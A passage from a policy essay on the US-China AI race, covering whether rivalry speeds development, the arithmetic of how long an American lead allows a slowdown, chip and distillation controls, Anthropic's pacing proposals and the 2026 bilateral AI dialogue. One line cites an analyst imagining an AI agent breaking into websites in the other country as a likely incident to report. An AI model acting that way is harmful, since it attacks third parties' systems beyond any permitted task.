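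That calculation assumes the newcomer does not change how much of the danger each company ignores, and it covers only a commercial prize. Governments may care more about which country wins than about which company does. They may also feel more enmity towards each other than companies do, which makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. So if rivalry with China speeds up American AI, it may do so mostly through government decisions on money, electricity and regulation.

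Rivalry has most clearly affected spending in China's chip industry, where American restrictions strengthened an existing effort to replace foreign suppliers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards AI and other core technologies. If she is right, competition led Beijing to regulate more, at least for a time.

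Evidence that rivalry has raised American spending is harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute since DeepSeek's R1 came as a surprise in January 2025, but Epoch AI attributes this to their rising revenue and funding. R1 also gave companies a reason to spend less, since it seemed to show that a good model needed fewer chips. Better evidence would be a budget that a company had set before R1 and then raised because of it.

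R1 led Z.ai and Baidu to release open-weight models, but these were Chinese companies responding to a Chinese rival. In the United States, competition with China probably contributed to the government's support for open models and to OpenAI's release of GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS models were not OpenAI's best, so their release is weak evidence about how fast the frontier is advancing.

American politicians and companies have used the rivalry to argue against regulation. President Trump described AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. In March 2025, less than two months after R1, OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for the action plan and warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote in its submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year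 ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

Abiri uses these examples to argue against the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. The examples show that the case for giving up safety rules was popular, but not that it decided policy. Congress did not enact the ban, and Trump's order on American AI leadership came in the same week as R1, too soon to be a response to it. Companies also dislike regulation for other reasons, so China may have given them a better argument for something they already wanted. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive had already suggested that the company might leave the European Union over its rules.

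Even if the rivalry prevented some rules, that might not have made AI develop faster. Abiri argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research behind this claim is about environmental regulation. The effect could also vary by rule. Requiring companies to publish safety reports would probably cause little delay, but limiting training compute could slow them considerably.

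Governments also compete by holding each other back, which the race models here leave out. Rivalry speeds up AI development overall only if any extra effort it produces outweighs the losses from chip controls and broken scientific ties.

Another objection is that the two countries may not be in the same race. If Chinese officials care more about adoption than about having the best models, as Chan argues, they gain less from being first and can accept a good model six months later. Even so, DeepSeek and Moonshot keep trying to match the best American models, and wider adoption would bring Chinese developers more money for their next models.

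American companies and officials could still speed up because they believe China is racing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, a company races if it expects its rival to, and a country could do the same. David Sacks's reaction to Kimi K3 shows that a rival about six months behind can still prompt calls not to slow down.

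## Would a larger American lead make it easier to slow down?

A larger lead would let American developers slow down for longer before a Chinese company overtook them. They could probably delay for seven to 14 months with their present lead, depending on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. But people who want a bigger lead rarely say how big it has to be, and the two governments have agreed on very little that would help them slow down together.

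### The case for building a lead first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. He thinks Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead, so he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". The measures he asked governments to take included keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

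Amodei's company had made a longer version of the argument in May. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up with the United States or even overtaken it. Anthropic thinks that acting now might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks China would be more willing to engage on safety if the American lead were large.

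Anthropic would profit from these policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. None of this makes the argument wrong, and readers can check it with some simple arithmetic.

### How long would seven months last?

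Let *L* be the lead, measured in months of progress at America's normal speed. Let *s* be the American speed after the slowdown and *r* the Chinese speed, both as shares of that normal speed. The lead shrinks by *r* − *s* every month, so

time until the lead is gone = *L* / (*r* − *s*)

delay to the frontier = (1 − *s*) × *L* / (*r* − *s*)

Suppose the lead is seven months, the United States drops to half speed and China continues at its current speed. China catches up after 7 / 0.5 = 14 months. American developers make seven months of progress in that time instead of 14, so the frontier is seven months behind where it would have been.

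| US speed | Chinese speed | Lead lasts | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 100% | 28 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 80% | 23 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 90% | 47 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 120% | 10 months | 5 months |

If China's speed doesn't change, the delay always equals the lead, as Amodei says. Braking harder only uses the lead up sooner. But if Chinese developers depend on American models and methods, they slow down too. When China drops to 80%, the same seven-month lead lasts about 23 months and buys almost 12 months of delay. In general, if China slows by a fraction *d* of any American slowdown,

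delay = *L* / (1 − *d*)

In the third row of the table, the United States loses 50 points of speed and China loses 20, so *d* is 0.4. This assumption matters because if China did not slow down, the United States would need a lead of almost 12 months for the same delay. China could also speed up, as in the last row, if Beijing saw an opportunity and spent more.

The best available evidence on *d* is indirect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is slightly larger, because a company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data for much less.

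These figures suggest that Chinese developers would catch up after an American delay of between seven and 14 months. It would take seven months if they kept everything they had learned from American work and continued at full speed without it. If the benefit of following disappeared completely as the gap closed, it would take 13 to 14 months, which is the lead the United States would have over an entirely independent China. Chinese developers would keep much of what they had learned, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

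This weakens the case for measures against distillation. They lengthen the American lead, but they also make China less dependent on the American frontier, so China would slow down less if the United States did. Cutting China off completely would raise the available delay to 13 or 14 months. The range for today's lead already extends that far, so the measures might add anywhere from almost nothing to six or seven months.

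Chip controls don't have this drawback, at least not to the same degree. If having 16 times as much compute adds 13 months to the lead, each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three. Halving China's compute would therefore lengthen the lead by about three months, and halving American compute would shorten it by about as much. ChinaTalk argues on similar grounds that the United States could restrict its own developers' compute without losing the lead.

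By the same rule, a 24-month lead would take roughly 170 times China's compute. Anthropic cites a study that projects America will have about 11 times China's compute if it tightens its restrictions, which would give it a lead of about 11 months. The study may count compute differently from IFP, and Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound as AI does more of the research. Still, the lower end of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range looks much more attainable than the upper end.

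It also matters how the lead grows. If American developers rush to extend their lead from seven months to 12 while China's pace stays the same, they bring the frontier forward by five months. Using the extra five months to slow down later only undoes the rush. A larger lead can delay the frontier beyond what the present lead allows only if it comes from slowing China.

### The slowdowns on offer

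Nobody who could halve the pace of AI development has proposed doing so. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also bars a new frontier model, for 14 days, from helping to develop later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

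A seven-month lead would cover two 90-day waits or three 60-day ones even if all progress stopped during each wait. In practice it would cover more, because research would continue with people and older models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made the same general argument in November 2025, that safety rules would cause too little delay to decide the race. Amodei now seems to agree. According to TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

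A single company faces more immediate competition from other American companies than from Chinese ones. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, whereas he puts their lead over Chinese models at up to six to 12 months. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A larger lead over China would not reduce the competition Anthropic faces from Google, so a common rule of the kind Gan modelled could slow progress at the frontier more than restraint by a single company.

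### How large is large enough?

Using up the whole lead would leave the two countries level, which American officials would hardly accept. If they insist on keeping a reserve of *R* months, the delay they can afford falls to

(*L* − *R*) / (1 − *d*)

If the United States leads by seven months, wants to keep six in reserve, and its rival does not change pace, it can delay by only one month. If the lead grew to 18 months but officials then decided they needed to keep 17, they could still delay by only one month.

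Qian argued in December that the American debate works much like this. Several people told her on a trip to Washington that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody could say how far would be enough. She thinks the reserve keeps growing because people bring in other comparisons, first China's talent, electricity and data, and then its commercial success, open-weight models and use of AI across the economy. If China's strength in any of these counts against slowing down, no lead in model capability can be enough.

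Her argument about electricity is mostly sound. China generates more electricity than the United States in total, but she points out that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The per-person figure is irrelevant, since a data centre needs only a small share of the national supply. Her better argument is that electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. That shortage could ease within a year or two if Chinese chipmakers raise their output of advanced chips as fast as they hope. So she is right about a slowdown of a few months, but less clearly right about one that lasts two years.

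Her argument is weaker on talent. She describes the flow of researchers as one-way, from China to the United States, but her figures leave out people who never moved. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that growing numbers stay there to work. She also uses DeepSeek's small staff as evidence of weakness, but a company that keeps within months of the frontier with so few people might gain a lot from a few experienced returnees. She may still be right that talent would matter little during a slowdown, because new researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

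Some history supports her wider argument. American developers did not slow down in late 2022, when their lead seemed much larger, though they also had less evidence of danger then. *Regulate or Compete?* notes that opponents of privacy rules and of breaking up large technology companies had used the same warning about China. David Sacks made this argument when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", which implies that using any of the lead to slow down would be a loss.

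Anthropic's delay and proposed waiting periods are evidence against the strongest version of Qian's claim, since Amodei didn't need a larger American lead for either. But he doesn't decide American policy. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A president who thinks that has no obvious reason to slow down, whether the lead is 12 months or 24.

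### Do controls help or hurt a joint slowdown?

If both countries agreed to slow down by the same amount, neither would have to give up any lead. Critics worry that chip controls make such an agreement less likely, because Beijing may see them, together with calls for pacing, as a plan to keep China permanently behind. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, where Amodei's proposal was described as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

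China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Beijing could restrict rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips give Washington less leverage than they appear to, because smuggling and more efficient methods get around the controls. It also criticises Washington for repeatedly changing its policy. A threat or an offer is less effective if the other side expects it to change within months.

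The opposite argument is that controls give China a reason to negotiate, because a country may want a joint slowdown much more if it expects to fall further behind than if it expects to catch up. Chris McGuire makes part of this case in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. Anthropic likewise calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states.

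Controls only work as bargaining power, though, if the United States is willing to trade some of them away, which conflicts with keeping its lead as large as possible. Letting China double its compute would shorten the US lead by roughly three months, by IFP's estimate, which could be worth accepting for an agreement that delayed the frontier by a year. American officials have not offered any such trade in the AI talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September talks left out chip controls.

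New controls did not end US-China talks in November, though this is only a small test of whether controls destroy trust. The United States announced its rule on remote computing three days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the meeting went ahead and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. The rule may still have made Beijing less willing to offer anything substantial.

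### What the US-China dialogue has produced

In September, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had discussed AI two years earlier, under President Biden. After Xi visited Washington later in September, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

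The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September announcements, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares the two countries' descriptions of the Shenzhen meeting.

| | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
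| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should work together on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

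"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so both names refer to the same technology. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own. The difference over Shenzhen matters more. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described an agreement on military decisions, including that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the remarks Rediff quotes from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi makes a general appeal and doesn't confirm the military agreement.

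Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help both countries notice dangerous models sooner, but it would not slow anyone down. On the day of the meeting, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

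Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which incidents to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. McGuire thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

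### What each side could check

Before agreeing to slow down, each government would want to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and whether developers are using them to train frontier models. A hotline would not be enough for such an agreement, and neither September announcement gives either government inspection rights.

Each country can already test the other's released models, and the American government has done so several times. But these tests don't show what a developer is training now. A country that raced in secret could gain three months, as a company could in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With a seven-month lead, the United States could lose that much twice and still be ahead. China has no lead to lose, so a larger American lead would reduce America's need for verification and increase China's.

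Large data centres use too much power to hide easily, and an inspector could roughly estimate from outside how many chips they hold. It is much harder to tell whether those chips are training a new model or serving customers. Chip controls also make verification harder, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips has good reason to hide them. But the proposed Chip Security Act, one of three bills Amodei supports, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. A similar system could help count American-made chips under an agreement, though it would miss Huawei's.

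Inspectors inside the companies could find out much more. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but TheZvi reports that they have not fully done so, partly to protect their intellectual property. If they hesitate to show their work to evaluators they have invited, they will be far more reluctant to show it to anyone reporting to Beijing. Chinese developers would presumably feel the same about inspectors reporting to Washington.
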